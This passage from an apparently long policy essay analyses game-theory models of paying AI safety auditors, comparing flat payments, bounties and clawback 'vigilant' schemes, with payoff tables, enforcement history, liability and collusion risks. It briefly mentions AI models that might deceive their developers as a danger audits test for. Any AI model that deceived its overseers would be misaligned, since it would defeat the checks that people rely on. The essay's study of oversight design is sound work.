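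Han and colleagues use a test called risk dominance to find out when companies would choose safety without an auditor. In this test, a company assumes its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and picks the option with the higher average payoff. Being safe would bring in 50 or 0, for an average of 25. Being unsafe would bring in either 100 × *s* × (1 − *r*) or half of that, for an average of 75 × *s* × (1 − *r*). The company therefore chooses safety when 3*s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, which means that *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). With a speed advantage (*s*) of 1.5, it chooses safety when the risk (*r*) is above 0.78.

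In the dilemma zone, where the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, companies cut corners although all of them would be better off if none did. The table shows the payoffs at several levels of risk, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and no effective auditor. A safe company racing against one that cuts corners always gets −1.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Expected result |
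|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49 | 60 | 120 | Companies cut corners, and all gain |
| 0.6 | 49 | 30 | 60 | Companies cut corners, and all lose |
| 0.7 | 49 | 22.5 | 45 | Companies cut corners, and all lose |
| 0.9 | 49 | 7.5 | 15 | Companies are safe |

At a risk of 0.7, a company that was certain its rival would be safe would also choose safety, because it would get 49 instead of the 45 it would get from cutting corners. But if it chose safety and its rival cut corners, it would get −1, so without that certainty, cutting corners is the better choice.

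A good auditor is most useful inside the dilemma zone. Companies are careful anyway when the risk is above this zone, and when it is below, they gain as a group from taking the risk, so an auditor that stopped them would make them worse off. These calculations count only the effects on the companies. If a disaster would also hurt the public, there is a case for safety at lower levels of risk.

The zone widens as more companies join the race, because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win. For *N* companies, Han and colleagues replace the 3 in the upper limit with *N* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). With five companies, this is about 11.4, which raises the upper limit from 0.78 to 0.94. The lower limit stays at 0.33. An industry with several frontier developers could therefore remain in the dilemma zone even if cutting corners were very likely to end in disaster.

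A larger speed advantage moves the zone upwards. If cutting corners made a company four times as fast, the zone for two companies would run from 0.75 to 0.92. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models that spread misinformation, with a speed advantage of around 4 and a risk of around 0.5, which is below the zone. They chose those figures for illustration. No one has reliable values for frontier AI, so a government can't use the model to determine whether the industry is in the dilemma zone.

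The formulas also assume a fairly short race for a very large prize. Han and colleagues find that in a long race, where income from existing products matters more, companies may be more cautious than is good for them as a group.

These results differ in places from those in the auditing paper. Both the 2024 paper and the 2023 preprint by Bova and colleagues appear to print the two conditions for the dilemma zone the wrong way round. They define *p* as the chance of avoiding disaster and state that companies are collectively better off being safe when *p* is greater than 1/*s*, but the derivation by Han and colleagues shows that *p* must be less than 1/*s*. The paper's main illustration, with a risk of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, falls inside the dilemma zone only if the conditions are the right way round. The auditing paper also appears to leave out the speed advantage when an unsafe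 company faces a safe one. This would reduce the 44 in the earlier table to 36, but the conclusion would still hold because 36 is also less than 49.

### Would companies know how good their auditor is?

The conditional strategy depends on whether companies can judge their auditor, and the Hugging Face investigation offers some evidence that they can. OpenAI hosted the investigators, paid for their computing and assembled data at their request, and nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth. OpenAI very likely formed a view of the investigators' ability. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments that prevent companies from watching the tests, which suggests that companies can often watch them now.

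A company may learn enough from one completed audit to decide how careful to be with its next system. It needs to know whether the auditor is capable of finding a problem, but not exactly which tests the auditor will run. Companies don't always see those details in advance. After METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said that it had understood the details of METR's "clever and well-designed" approach only when it read the final report, according to a statement that Casper and colleagues quote.

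If companies could not tell auditors apart, they would respond to the average detection rate. Suppose half of all auditors were high-quality, making that rate 0.3. With the earlier figures, a company with a safe rival would then get 52 by cutting corners and 49 by being careful. Safety would become the better choice only when about 70% of auditors were high-quality, so one auditor investing in quality would not change any company's behaviour.

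When companies can see how good their auditors are, a single good auditor can make its own clients safe, even if every other auditor is careless. But companies with careless auditors also know they can cut corners with little risk of being caught.

### Auditors that care about more than money

Bova and colleagues study how behaviour develops over time using evolutionary game theory, which models people and firms as learning by imitation. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Occasionally, one tries a new strategy at random. The others compare their results with their peers' and tend to copy whoever is doing better, with a higher chance of copying when the difference is larger. Under a flat payment, a low-quality auditor always earns 1 more than a high-quality one, so low-quality auditing tends to spread. In the dilemma zone, the companies respond by cutting corners.

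Large AI companies may plan ahead more than this method assumes, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Some auditors may also care about more than profit. METR did not charge for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and a much less thorough investigation would have been far less trouble. A non-profit that exists to make AI safer is unlikely to dismiss its engineers because a careless competitor makes more money.

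A flat payment could be very useful to an auditor whose staff already want to do careful work. It would help to pay their salaries, and if it were large enough to cover computing as well, the auditor would no longer need free credits from the company it was investigating. Flat payments would be a reasonable way for a government to keep today's best auditors in business.

Paying every auditor the same would be a poor way to build a larger industry. There are only a few hundred specialists now, and a mandatory scheme would need many more. Some newcomers would share METR's motives, but others would come for the money and would profit more by skipping the expensive parts of the work. The government would have to pay both groups the same because it could not tell their audits apart.

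## Why not reward auditors for each danger they find?

A government that cannot judge the quality of audits could instead pay auditors by results. Under an adversarial incentive, an auditor is paid only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. Bova and colleagues called this a "bounty incentive" in the 2023 preprint of their paper.

A government that rewarded auditors for each danger they found would pay nothing until somebody found one. It would not need to inspect an auditor's staff or methods, because an auditor whose tools didn't work would never be paid. While many companies were neglecting safety, auditors could make a lot of money by building better tools. Once the companies had improved, the payments would stop by themselves.

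### The older case for paying by results

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed something similar for law enforcement in general. As Landes and Posner (1974) summarise the plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private firms would investigate offences, catch the offenders and take them to court. A firm that won would keep the whole fine, and a firm that lost would pay the defendant's legal costs. Becker and Stigler also considered penalising enforcers for signs of weak enforcement, but preferred a method that "rewards success" (quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, 2021).

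A bounty for each danger found might make an AI auditor less anxious to please its client, just as an enforcer who keeps the fine has little reason to accept a smaller bribe. For centuries, when England had no public prosecutors, its authorities paid people for catching offenders and getting them convicted, and shared the fines with them. England gradually abandoned this system during the nineteenth century.

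Landes and Posner thought that private enforcers would enforce too much. A government can save money by setting a high fine and catching few offenders, but a high fine encourages private firms to catch more. In *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, Polinsky (1979) argued that private firms are more likely to enforce too little where offences do great harm, because successful enforcers run out of people to fine.

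Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people could gain from committing an offence. Their gains range evenly from $0 to $100, and the fine is $100, the most any of them can pay. If an enforcer catches half of all offenders, an offender loses $50 on average, so the 500 people who would gain less than that obey the law. The enforcer catches 250 of the other 500 and collects $25,000. If it caught 90% of offenders, only 100 people would offend, and it would collect $9,000. If it caught every offender, nobody would offend and it would collect nothing. A single firm that kept the fines and wanted the most profit would therefore never catch more than half of offenders, however much harm the offence did.

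Polinsky found that a government could correct this by paying enforcers an amount other than the fine, as long as many enforcers competed. The correction might not work with only one enforcer. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on the same problem, strengthens the argument that enforcers may hold back because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their income.

### Why a good auditor earns nothing

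AI auditing is a more extreme case, because a company may know how good its auditor is before it decides how to behave. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a high-quality auditor has a detection rate of 0.6 and makes 1 less per audit than a low-quality one, which finds nothing. With a bounty of *g*, their average profits per audit are:

| What the auditor's clients do | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
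|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 |
| Always cut corners | −1 + 0.6*g* | 0 |
| Follow the conditional strategy | −1 | 0 |

Companies on the conditional strategy develop safely only when their auditor is high-quality, so a high-quality auditor has no dangers to find at these companies. A low-quality auditor also finds none, because it can't detect the many dangers that are present.

An auditor can work this out before deciding whether to invest. If it invests, its clients will behave safely and it will lose 1 per audit. If it does not invest, its clients will cut corners and it will break even, so it does better by staying low-quality. The bounty affects neither result, so even a bounty of 1,000 would fail.

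A bounty can even favour the worse auditor. Suppose a low-quality auditor caught 10% of unsafe companies instead of none. All its clients would be cutting corners, so it would earn a bounty in one out of ten audits, while the high-quality auditor would still earn none.

### What happens when auditors learn by imitation

This reasoning assumes everybody thinks ahead perfectly. Bova and colleagues also tested bounties in their evolutionary model, where auditors and companies instead learn by imitation.

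In this method, a company or auditor has a 50% probability of copying the strategy of a peer that earns the same. The probability approaches 100% if the peer earns much more and 0% if the peer earns much less. The learning rate sets how sharply the probability responds to the difference in earnings. The chosen rate makes a company or auditor at least 90% likely to copy a peer whose earnings are higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely earnings vary.

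Experiments with new strategies are so rare that each one either dies out or spreads to the whole group before the next begins. The industry therefore spends almost all its time in one of six states. In each state, all auditors are of the same quality (high or low) and all companies follow the same strategy (always safe, always unsafe or conditional). The probability that each experiment will spread determines how much time the industry spends in each state over the long run.

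The main example has a bounty of 1.2 and lies in the dilemma zone, where companies cut corners although all would be better off if none did. If the auditors are high-quality, companies become safe, either always or conditionally. The auditors then have nobody to catch, so they stop investing in quality. Any companies that were always safe go back to cutting corners, and after that the industry hardly ever changes. In the long run, no auditor invests in quality, and the companies behave as they would without any auditing.

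This result is weaker evidence against bounties than it appears. Even if every client were unsafe, a high-quality auditor would collect an average of only 0.72 per audit (0.6 × 1.2), which is 0.28 less than its extra cost of 1. To break even, it would need a bounty of about 1.67 instead of 1.2. Auditors in this example would therefore have abandoned quality even if companies had never adapted to them. The published figure shows only that a small bounty fails. The claim by Bova and colleagues that spending more would not help depends on the backward reasoning.

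### Would a larger bounty work?

With a bounty above 1.67, good auditing can return from time to time. When every company cuts corners, a high-quality auditor makes a profit and other auditors copy it. Companies respond by becoming safe. Auditors then earn too little from bounties to keep investing in quality, and companies start cutting corners again.

The industry spends most of this cycle with bad auditors. Once companies have adopted the conditional strategy, an auditor that improves loses money because its clients become safe. Good auditing can return only if companies happen to drift into cutting corners whatever their auditor does. This can happen because always cutting corners earns the same as the conditional strategy while all the auditors are bad, but it takes a long time. If auditors always copy a better-paid peer and the example's other figures stay the same, auditors in the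 model are good less than a tenth of the time, whether the bounty is 2 or 2,000.

Bounties do better in another model. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) simulates users, AI developers and regulators, and rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, enforcement and unsafe development rose and fell in a repeating cycle. With the figures used in the paper, regulators do better by enforcing the rules when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. On average over a full cycle, two thirds of developers are safe. In other simulations, users never came to trust AI. Regulators had no reward to earn because nobody was using the products, and developers ignored safety.

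The two models differ in what companies know. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, developers respond to the regulators as a whole, so one regulator can improve without immediately making the developers it checks behave safely. In the auditing model, each company knows how good its own auditor is and adapts to that.

If AI companies could not tell auditors apart, larger bounties would reduce corner-cutting in the auditing model too. Auditors would have a reason to invest until unsafe companies became so rare that a good auditor only just broke even. That would leave about a third of companies unsafe with a bounty of 5, and about a sixth with a bounty of 10. A government that wanted to use bounties should therefore try to stop companies learning about their auditors. That would be difficult, since a company can learn a lot by watching an audit.

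The case for bounties is also stronger because even careful companies make honest mistakes. Suppose 10% of a good auditor's clients were unsafe by accident. The auditor would find a problem in 6% of its audits, and a bounty of about 17 would cover its extra cost. The government would spend an average of 1 per audit. But the auditor would wait an average of about 17 audits for each payment, and there are few frontier companies to audit. If only 1% of its clients were unsafe, the average wait would be about 167 audits, and a small organisation could go bankrupt long before then.

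The scheme would also fail if the low-quality auditor could catch 6% or more of unsafe companies. All its clients would be cutting corners, so it would collect at least as many bounties as the good auditor without paying for quality.

The model gives auditors only two levels of quality, but a real auditor could aim for something in between. With the figures in the main example, a detection rate of about 0.43 is enough to make companies behave safely. An auditor with a rate of 0.4 would leave its clients cutting corners and collect a bounty on 40% of them. Raising the bounty would make this more profitable. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) similarly concludes that when the inspector moves first, a stronger incentive to enforce the law leads to more offences.

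### Invented findings and hostile companies

Paying for findings also gives auditors a reason to invent or exaggerate them. The temptation is greatest when companies are safe, because an honest auditor then earns no bounties. A low-quality auditor could collect a bounty for a false alarm that took almost no effort to write. If auditors accused safe companies as often as unsafe ones, companies would have less reason to be safe. Bova and colleagues warn that this would also destroy the auditors' reputation.

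The developers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had this problem when they paid outsiders to report security flaws. False and AI-generated reports overwhelmed the small team, which stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026 (TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, submitters labelled every report critical. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them did not work either, because they could open new accounts the next day.

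A government could identify the culprits more easily, because it would deal with a few licensed auditors, which could not just open new accounts and would not want to lose their licences. But checking the reports might be harder. A programmer can often test whether a reported software flaw is real, while a claim that a model might deceive its developers could take weeks to investigate.

The government could penalise auditors for false findings, much as Becker and Stigler wanted unsuccessful enforcers to pay the defendant's costs. But it would have to set the penalty carefully. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* shows in a model that stronger penalties for wrongful arrest protect innocent people but can allow more crime. If the penalties are too weak, police investigate less carefully, which also weakens deterrence. Similarly, an auditor facing a heavy penalty might not report a danger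 it could not prove, and early evidence about AI risks is often uncertain.

Bova and colleagues also worry that bounties would create hostility between auditors and companies. Many people who care about AI safety work inside AI companies, and they may find it harder to agree with outsiders who profit from accusing their employer. Companies and sympathetic academics might publicly attack the auditors. A company might also give auditors as little access as the law allowed, so they would detect fewer dangers. Auditors should not be so friendly that they overlook problems, but a bounty gives companies an extra reason not to cooperate.

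### Reputation scores can be hidden bounties

A government could create an adversarial incentive by accident. Suppose it published a trust score for each auditor, based on how many dangers the auditor had found, and auditors with high scores got most of the future work. Auditors would receive no bounties, but their income would still depend on how many dangers they found. A good auditor whose clients were all safe would score no higher than an auditor that never looked for dangers.

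Removing cash rewards may not remove the pressure to produce findings. Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, ask why American public enforcers seek billions of dollars in penalties each year even though they earn salaries rather than a share of the money.

Bova and colleagues recommend that reputation systems reward truthfulness. A second version of Alalawi and colleagues' model shows how a score based on quality could help. In this version, users reject AI products if the regulator has a bad reputation, and regulators earn money only when people use the products. In one example, a good regulator receives 4 and spends 0.5 on doing its job properly, so it keeps 3.5 even when every developer is safe, while a bad regulator gets nothing. Good regulation can last under these conditions, but not when doing the job properly costs 5. The model assumes that users already know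 which regulators are good. If the government had that information about auditors, it could simply pay the good ones.

### Why bug bounties are different

Bug bounties can work, despite curl's experience. Many technology companies pay outside researchers for valid reports of security flaws, and OpenAI has done so since 2023. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes consistently find flaws and cost only about as much as hiring a few more software engineers.

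Bug bounties avoid this problem because the company itself offers the reward. It wants to know about flaws and usually faces no punishment beyond the cost of fixing them, so it has no reason to behave differently when good researchers are looking. New software also brings new mistakes, so good researchers do not run out of flaws to find. They tend to earn more than poor researchers, whereas good auditors in the model earn less than bad ones.

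A bug bounty is a poor substitute for an audit. Researchers might report a hundred flaws without addressing a basic problem in the system's design. A lack of reports would not show that a company had met a safety standard, because a bounty does not require anyone to examine the whole system.

Bug bounties would become much more like adversarial incentives if a regulator punished companies directly for what researchers found. If three serious reports were enough to delay a model's release, for example, the company would have a reason to limit what researchers could examine, dispute their reports and keep the best researchers away.

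## Can a government pay every auditor and take the money back after a missed danger?

Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive". The government pays every auditor the same sum for each company it audits, and takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. An auditor whose clients are all safe keeps the whole payment, whereas it would earn nothing under a bounty. The reasoning is that a deterrent costs money to maintain even when nobody is misbehaving.

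Suppose the payment is 1.2. As before, a high-quality auditor has a detection rate of 0.6 and makes 1 less per audit than a low-quality one, which finds nothing. If the government discovers every miss, their average profits per audit are:

| What the auditor's clients do | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always cut corners | −0.57 | 0 |
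| Follow the conditional strategy | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. A good auditor's conditional clients are safe, so it has no danger to miss. It keeps the 1.2 and makes 0.2 after paying for its staff and tools. A bad auditor's clients cut corners, and it fails to notice and has to return the money. Good auditing is now more profitable, even though the government still can't tell a good audit from a bad one when it pays.

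When companies are always safe, there is no danger to miss, so the scheme works like a flat payment. A bad auditor keeps its 1.2 and makes 1 more in profit than a good one.

In the model, even a good auditor loses money on average when companies always cut corners. Two companies race each other, and the auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so it keeps an average of 0.43 and spends 1, a loss of 0.57. If the government judged each company separately, the average loss would fall to 0.28.

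A government might prefer to leave auditors' pay alone and increase the penalties for AI companies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies AI models that check other models' work, describes why heavier penalties can work less well than expected. In some inspection games, a heavier penalty for the party under inspection makes the inspector check less often, and that party's behaviour depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Economists call this the "paradox of penalties". The paradox only partly applies to the auditing model, where companies see their auditor's quality before they act and a harsher penalty does help to deter them. But a harsher penalty for companies would still give a bad auditor no reason to improve.

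### How large must the payment be?

An auditor that thinks ahead compares what it would make by investing in quality and by not investing, given how its clients would respond. If it invests, its clients are safe and it makes *g* − 1, where *g* is the payment. If it doesn't, its clients cut corners and it keeps the payment only if it catches both of them, so it makes *g* × *p*² on average, where *p* is the bad auditor's detection rate.

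Investing is therefore better when *g* − 1 is greater than *gp*², which means that *g* must be greater than 1/(1 − *p*²). For any other difference in profits between bad and good auditors, that difference replaces the 1:

*g* > profit gap ÷ (1 − *p*²)

If the bad auditor detects nothing, the payment only has to exceed the profit gap of 1. If its detection rate is 0.5, the payment must exceed 1.33, because the bad auditor would sometimes catch both companies and keep the payment.

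By the same formula, a payment of 1.2 is enough to discourage a bad auditor whose detection rate is below about 0.41. In the main example, companies become safe when the detection rate passes about 0.43, so this payment discourages nearly every auditor too weak to deter its clients.

The vigilant incentive also discourages auditors from aiming for middling quality. Under a bounty, an auditor with a detection rate of 0.4 could do well by leaving its clients unsafe and catching some of them. Under the vigilant incentive, it would keep its payment in only 16% of races. If it raised its detection rate slightly, to the point where its clients became safe, it would keep every payment. But the auditor would gain nothing from improving further, so auditors might settle just above that point and fall below it when AI systems became harder to test.

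The model has no false alarms, so it leaves out a serious loophole. An auditor loses its money only if it misses a danger, so a bad auditor could protect itself by reporting that every company was unsafe. Safe companies would protest, and the government would have to investigate. A real scheme would need to penalise false alarms too, and those penalties would bring their own difficulties.

### Why some auditors stay bad

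If everybody thought ahead perfectly, a payment of 1.2 would make every auditor good in the dilemma zone. When auditors and companies learn by imitation instead, Bova and colleagues find that good auditing becomes much more common than under a bounty, but some auditors remain bad because the industry moves through a cycle.

When all the auditors are good and all the companies follow the conditional strategy, a good auditor makes 0.2 and a bad one would make 0, so the auditors have no reason to change. The companies all behave safely, and a company that was always safe would earn the same as the others. The always-safe strategy can therefore spread by chance. With 50 companies, each time one company tries it, there is a 1 in 50 chance that all the others end up adopting it.

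Once companies behave safely whatever their auditor does, an auditor that dismisses its engineers and stops testing earns 1.2 instead of 0.2, and the others copy it. Companies then discover that nobody is checking and go back to cutting corners.

What happens next depends on which kind of corner-cutting spreads. While every auditor is bad, the conditional strategy and always cutting corners earn the same, so they are equally likely to spread. If companies adopt the conditional strategy, an auditor that improves makes 0.2 instead of 0, and good auditing soon returns. If companies always cut corners, an auditor that improves loses 0.57. Auditors then stay bad until companies drift back to the conditional strategy, which again has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over each time a company tries it.

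When the industry gets stuck, it therefore stays stuck for about as long as a good period lasts, but it gets stuck in only about half of the cycles. With the main example's figures, and if auditors always copy a better-paid peer, auditors are good a little under two thirds of the time, compared with less than a tenth under a bounty.

In this model, good companies cause the collapse. Auditors stay careful because their clients are ready to cut corners as soon as the auditing gets worse. If a company is sincerely committed to safety, a careless auditor has no danger to miss, so the government never gets the evidence it needs to take back the auditor's payment. In practice, even sincere companies make mistakes that a careless auditor would miss, so carelessness should be somewhat less profitable than the model implies.

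A larger payment makes it easier to escape the bad state. If *g* is above about 2.78 (1 ÷ 0.36), a good auditor makes a profit even when all its clients cut corners. Auditors then improve without waiting for companies to change, and in the same calculation they are good more than 90% of the time. The appendix to the 2024 paper reports this effect for a payment of 2, which doesn't fit the paper's payoffs because a good auditor would still lose 0.28. A payment of 2 would be enough if the auditor had to catch only one company to keep it. Larger payments can also harm society, because auditors may keep slowing companies down where the risk is worth taking.

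### How fragile is the result?

Bova and colleagues varied the assumptions to see when the vigilant incentive stops working. Several of their results come down to how much more a good auditor makes than a bad one when companies follow the conditional strategy. In the main example, this advantage is only 0.2. The arithmetic for some possible changes is:

| Change to the main example | Good auditor's advantage |
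|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Profit gap falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Profit gap rises from 1 to 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Bad auditor's detection rate rises from 0 to 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 10% of the payment becomes a bounty | 0.08 |
| 20% of the payment becomes a bounty | −0.04 |

The scheme fails when the profit gap is larger than the payment. Nobody has measured this gap, and it can change quickly. If a law fixed the payment and the price of the computing needed for a thorough audit then doubled, good auditing could go from slightly profitable to unprofitable within a year. The government would not notice immediately, because the audit reports would look the same.

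The paper also tests a mix of the two kinds of incentive. Turning 10% of the payment into a bounty slightly weakens the market for good audits, while turning 20% into a bounty eliminates it. The table suggests that the larger bounty fails because it leaves too little of the ordinary payment. Good auditors with safe clients never collect the bounty, so they receive only the rest. With a total payment of 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves them 0.96, which doesn't cover the extra cost of a good audit, which is 1. If the total payment were 2, up to half of it could become a bounty and the rest would still cover that cost.

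The number of companies matters more. When the researchers reduced it from 50 to 10, companies' behaviour became more erratic and fewer auditors were good in the dilemma zone. Chance has more influence in a small group. A strategy that earns the same as the others now has a 1 in 10 probability of taking over, so good periods end sooner. Good auditors are present just under half of the time with 10 companies, compared with a little under two thirds in the same calculation with 50. The researchers concede that auditing may then no longer be enough to protect society from the risks of large companies' systems. Frontier AI is closer to this case than to the main example, and may have fewer than 10 companies that matter.

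Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 does not change the result. Auditors in the model already respond quickly to differences in profit, and the slow part of the cycle is the drift in companies' behaviour. But the number of auditors affects only how they learn from each other, since they do not compete for clients or set prices. Bova and colleagues expect that adding this competition to the model would lead to fewer good auditors in small markets.

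The speed of learning matters too. When the researchers cut the likelihood of copying a peer who earns one standard deviation more from 90% to 75%, behaviour became less stable and auditing less effective, while raising it to 95% made auditing more effective. A real auditor might take years to find out that careful competitors were earning more, especially if the government was slow to discover missed dangers.

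### Penalties for careless auditors

The government could go further and fine an auditor whose negligence contributes to a disaster. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a high enough fine almost eliminates low-quality auditing, except where the risk of disaster is very low. They point out that fines for auditors can be much smaller than fines for AI companies. An auditor doesn't stand to win the race to market, so a smaller fine is enough to change its behaviour.

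The fine gives bad auditors a reason to improve. Without it, a bad auditor whose clients always cut corners returns its payments but still breaks even. Suppose, as a simplified example, that it must pay 5 if a danger it missed leads to a disaster, and that the risk of disaster is 0.6. It would then lose 3 on average. A good auditor with the same clients would lose 0.57 if the government fined only negligence, so the bad auditor would do better by improving, even before companies changed their behaviour.

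The scheme is much harder to get right if good auditors are also fined for bad luck. A good auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 misses at least one of two unsafe companies 64% of the time. If it were fined whenever a miss led to disaster, its average loss would rise from 0.57 to about 2.5. That is still better than losing 3, but an auditor facing either loss would probably leave the market. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would take part if high-quality auditors were likely to face large fines.

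Their answer is to spare auditors that did everything they could and were honest about how confident they were. This is fair, but it requires the government to distinguish a careful auditor that was unlucky from a careless one. The vigilant incentive was attractive because it seemed to avoid that judgment, since the government could simply take back its payment after every miss. A government that imposes heavy fines needs investigators who can reconstruct an audit and decide whether it was good enough, although only after something has gone wrong.

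### Would auditors want the work?

An auditor can refuse to join a scheme that might ruin it. Bova and colleagues admit that it would be odd to run a business in which one missed danger could threaten the firm. They mostly avoid this problem in their model by assuming that auditors have no better option. An auditor that stays out makes 0, the same as a bad auditor whose clients cut corners.

Real auditors have other options, since an engineer who can test frontier models can usually get a job building them. If the people in a good auditing firm could make the equivalent of 0.5 per audit elsewhere, the payment would have to exceed 1.5 to attract them, even if 1.2 were enough to make good auditing more profitable than bad.

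Each loss is also large compared with the profit from a single audit. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor makes 0.2 from an ordinary audit and loses 1 if the government takes the payment back, so each miss cancels the profit from five other audits. An auditor that issues four reports a year would need 15 months to recover. If it also had to pay a fine of 5, it would need 30 audits, or seven and a half years.

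A good auditor could still make a profit on average. Suppose that 10% of its clients are unsafe by accident and that the government judges each company separately. The auditor misses 40% of these unsafe clients, so it loses its payment in 4% of audits. This costs it about 0.05 per audit on average, leaving a profit of about 0.15. A large firm with hundreds of clients could treat the occasional lost payment as a normal expense.

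A small auditor of frontier AI can't spread the risk this way, because it has few clients and they tend to build similar systems. If it lacks a test for a new kind of deception, it may miss the same danger at every company and have to return several payments at once. It will probably have spent the money on salaries and computing by then. The government could instead hold the payments back for a few years, but the auditor would need enough savings or credit to operate in the meantime.

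Brundage and colleagues have a similar concern about lawsuits. Auditors usually have much less money than AI developers or insurers, and could be liable for sums far out of proportion to their fees. They may therefore "rationally decline" to audit the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check. They might also fear that a company will sue them if a critical report lowers its share price. Insurance may be hard to buy, since some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI from their policies.

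Their remedy is a "safe harbour", a legal protection for auditors that act in good faith and follow established best practices. They want it to be narrow so that victims of a disaster can still hold someone responsible. A safe harbour could be combined with a vigilant incentive if it protected auditors from lawsuits but still let the government take back its payment. If it protected the payment too, a bad auditor could follow the right procedures, find nothing and still keep the money.

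Some theoretical work in accounting suggests that liability need not drive auditors away. *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Laux and Newman, 2009) models an auditor that investigates a potential client before deciding whether to accept it. In the model, auditors turn away fewer clients when liability is moderate than when it is very weak or very strict.

If an auditor has to compensate investors for a bad audit, investors have less to lose and will finance the company more cheaply. The company can use the savings to pay the auditor more. Because a better audit also helps prevent bad investments, the company raises the fee by more than the auditor's expected damages. Legal costs, criminal penalties and lost reputation do not compensate investors, so they bring no such savings and make auditors more likely to refuse the work.

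A vigilant incentive resembles the second group of costs, because the auditor returns the money to the government and the company's investors get nothing. An AI company may still pay more for an auditor willing to take the risk, but it makes no matching saving to offset the higher fee. The finding therefore supports keeping the auditor's losses moderate, but gives little reason to expect AI companies to cover them.

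Auditors can survive mistakes if they lose only part of their deposit each time. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a scheme for checking add-ons to AI models, in which auditors put down deposits, vote on whether an add-on is safe, and lose some of their deposit if they are outvoted. In a simulation with 20 auditors and 600 rounds, fully honest auditors' deposits grew from 100 tokens to 189. Auditors that were right 80% of the time finished with 148, while dishonest ones lost nearly everything. But the scheme requires several auditors to check the same product and most of them to be honest, and frontier AI may not have enough auditors for that. It would also punish an auditor that was the only one to notice a real danger.

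### Paying auditors to join

Bova and colleagues suggest attracting auditors by paying them for taking part as well as for doing the job well. They rely on *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), by their co-author Han. In Han's model, pairs of players decide whether to join an agreement to cooperate, and then whether to keep it. Joining has a cost. An institution can spend a limited budget on rewarding players who join, rewarding those who keep the agreement or punishing those who break it. Cooperation increased significantly when the institution set aside part of the budget to reward players who joined. With a large enough budget, rewarding players who kept the agreement worked better than punishing those who broke it.

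The comparison with auditing is loose because Han's institution can see who keeps the agreement, while a government can't directly see which auditors are good. Suppose the government added a joining payment of 0.5 that auditors could always keep. With conditional clients, a good auditor would then make 0.7 and a bad one 0.5. The good auditor's advantage would still be 0.2, and it would have more money to survive a missed danger. But a bad auditor would now have a reason to join too, because it would be paid for doing nothing useful.

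A joining payment might be most useful at the beginning. If every company cuts corners and responds slowly to better auditing, the first good auditor loses 0.57 per audit while it waits for its clients to change. A temporary grant could cover that loss. Bova and colleagues also want governments to support new entrants to keep a few large auditors from dominating the market or buying up their rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have much of the technical skill audits require.

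These measures might increase the number of auditors, but there would still be few frontier AI companies for them to audit. A firm that would be profitable with 100 clients may not be worth starting for five. Some governments also expect to license very few auditors. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a pilot scheme in Connecticut's 2026 AI law lets a state department approve at most five outside organisations to verify companies' safety. Even with all five approved, the scheme could lose a fifth of its auditors after one serious miss.

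The cost may also discourage a government from starting. It has to keep paying auditors even when every company is safe and they find no danger, so a finance ministry may doubt that the spending is worthwhile. Bova and colleagues reply that the expense could be small compared with the harm it prevents, and that AI companies or their users could contribute. They also suggest that companies make voluntary safety agreements, which auditors could help to enforce. These agreements might let the government keep its payments low, but companies would have little reason to agree to limit harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

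### Could companies pay auditors to look away?

A vigilant incentive should make lenient auditing less attractive than a flat payment does. If the government took the money back after every missed danger, a lenient auditor could attract many corner-cutting clients and still earn nothing from them.

But a company could cancel a good auditor's advantage by paying lenient auditors more than strict ones. In the main example, that advantage is only 0.2 per audit, so an extra 0.2 would be enough. The extra could be a bribe, but it could also be a higher fee, a promise of future work or a consulting contract. A government payment of 2 would raise the amount needed to 1, but reaching the market first may be worth so much that companies could easily afford it.

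Bova and colleagues recognise that such rewards may outweigh anything a government could offer. They do not include collusion in the model, but warn that corrupt auditing might be worse than none because it would reassure people who ought to act. They argue that a market with many auditors and overlapping responsibilities would be harder to corrupt than a single regulator, since a company would have to win over most of the auditors it might work with. This is reasonable for a large market, but less so for one with five auditors and a handful of companies, where everyone would know each other and many of the auditors' staff would have worked for their clients or hope to do so.

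They also expect government monitoring to make collusion harder to hide, and suggest developing formal tests for it, based on methods that have supplied evidence in competition cases. Journalists and other commentators might also help, and a later model, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), includes them as possible watchdogs over both developers and regulators. An auditor that has agreed to ignore a danger will return its payment only if someone outside the agreement discovers that danger.

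## How can a government find out what an auditor missed?

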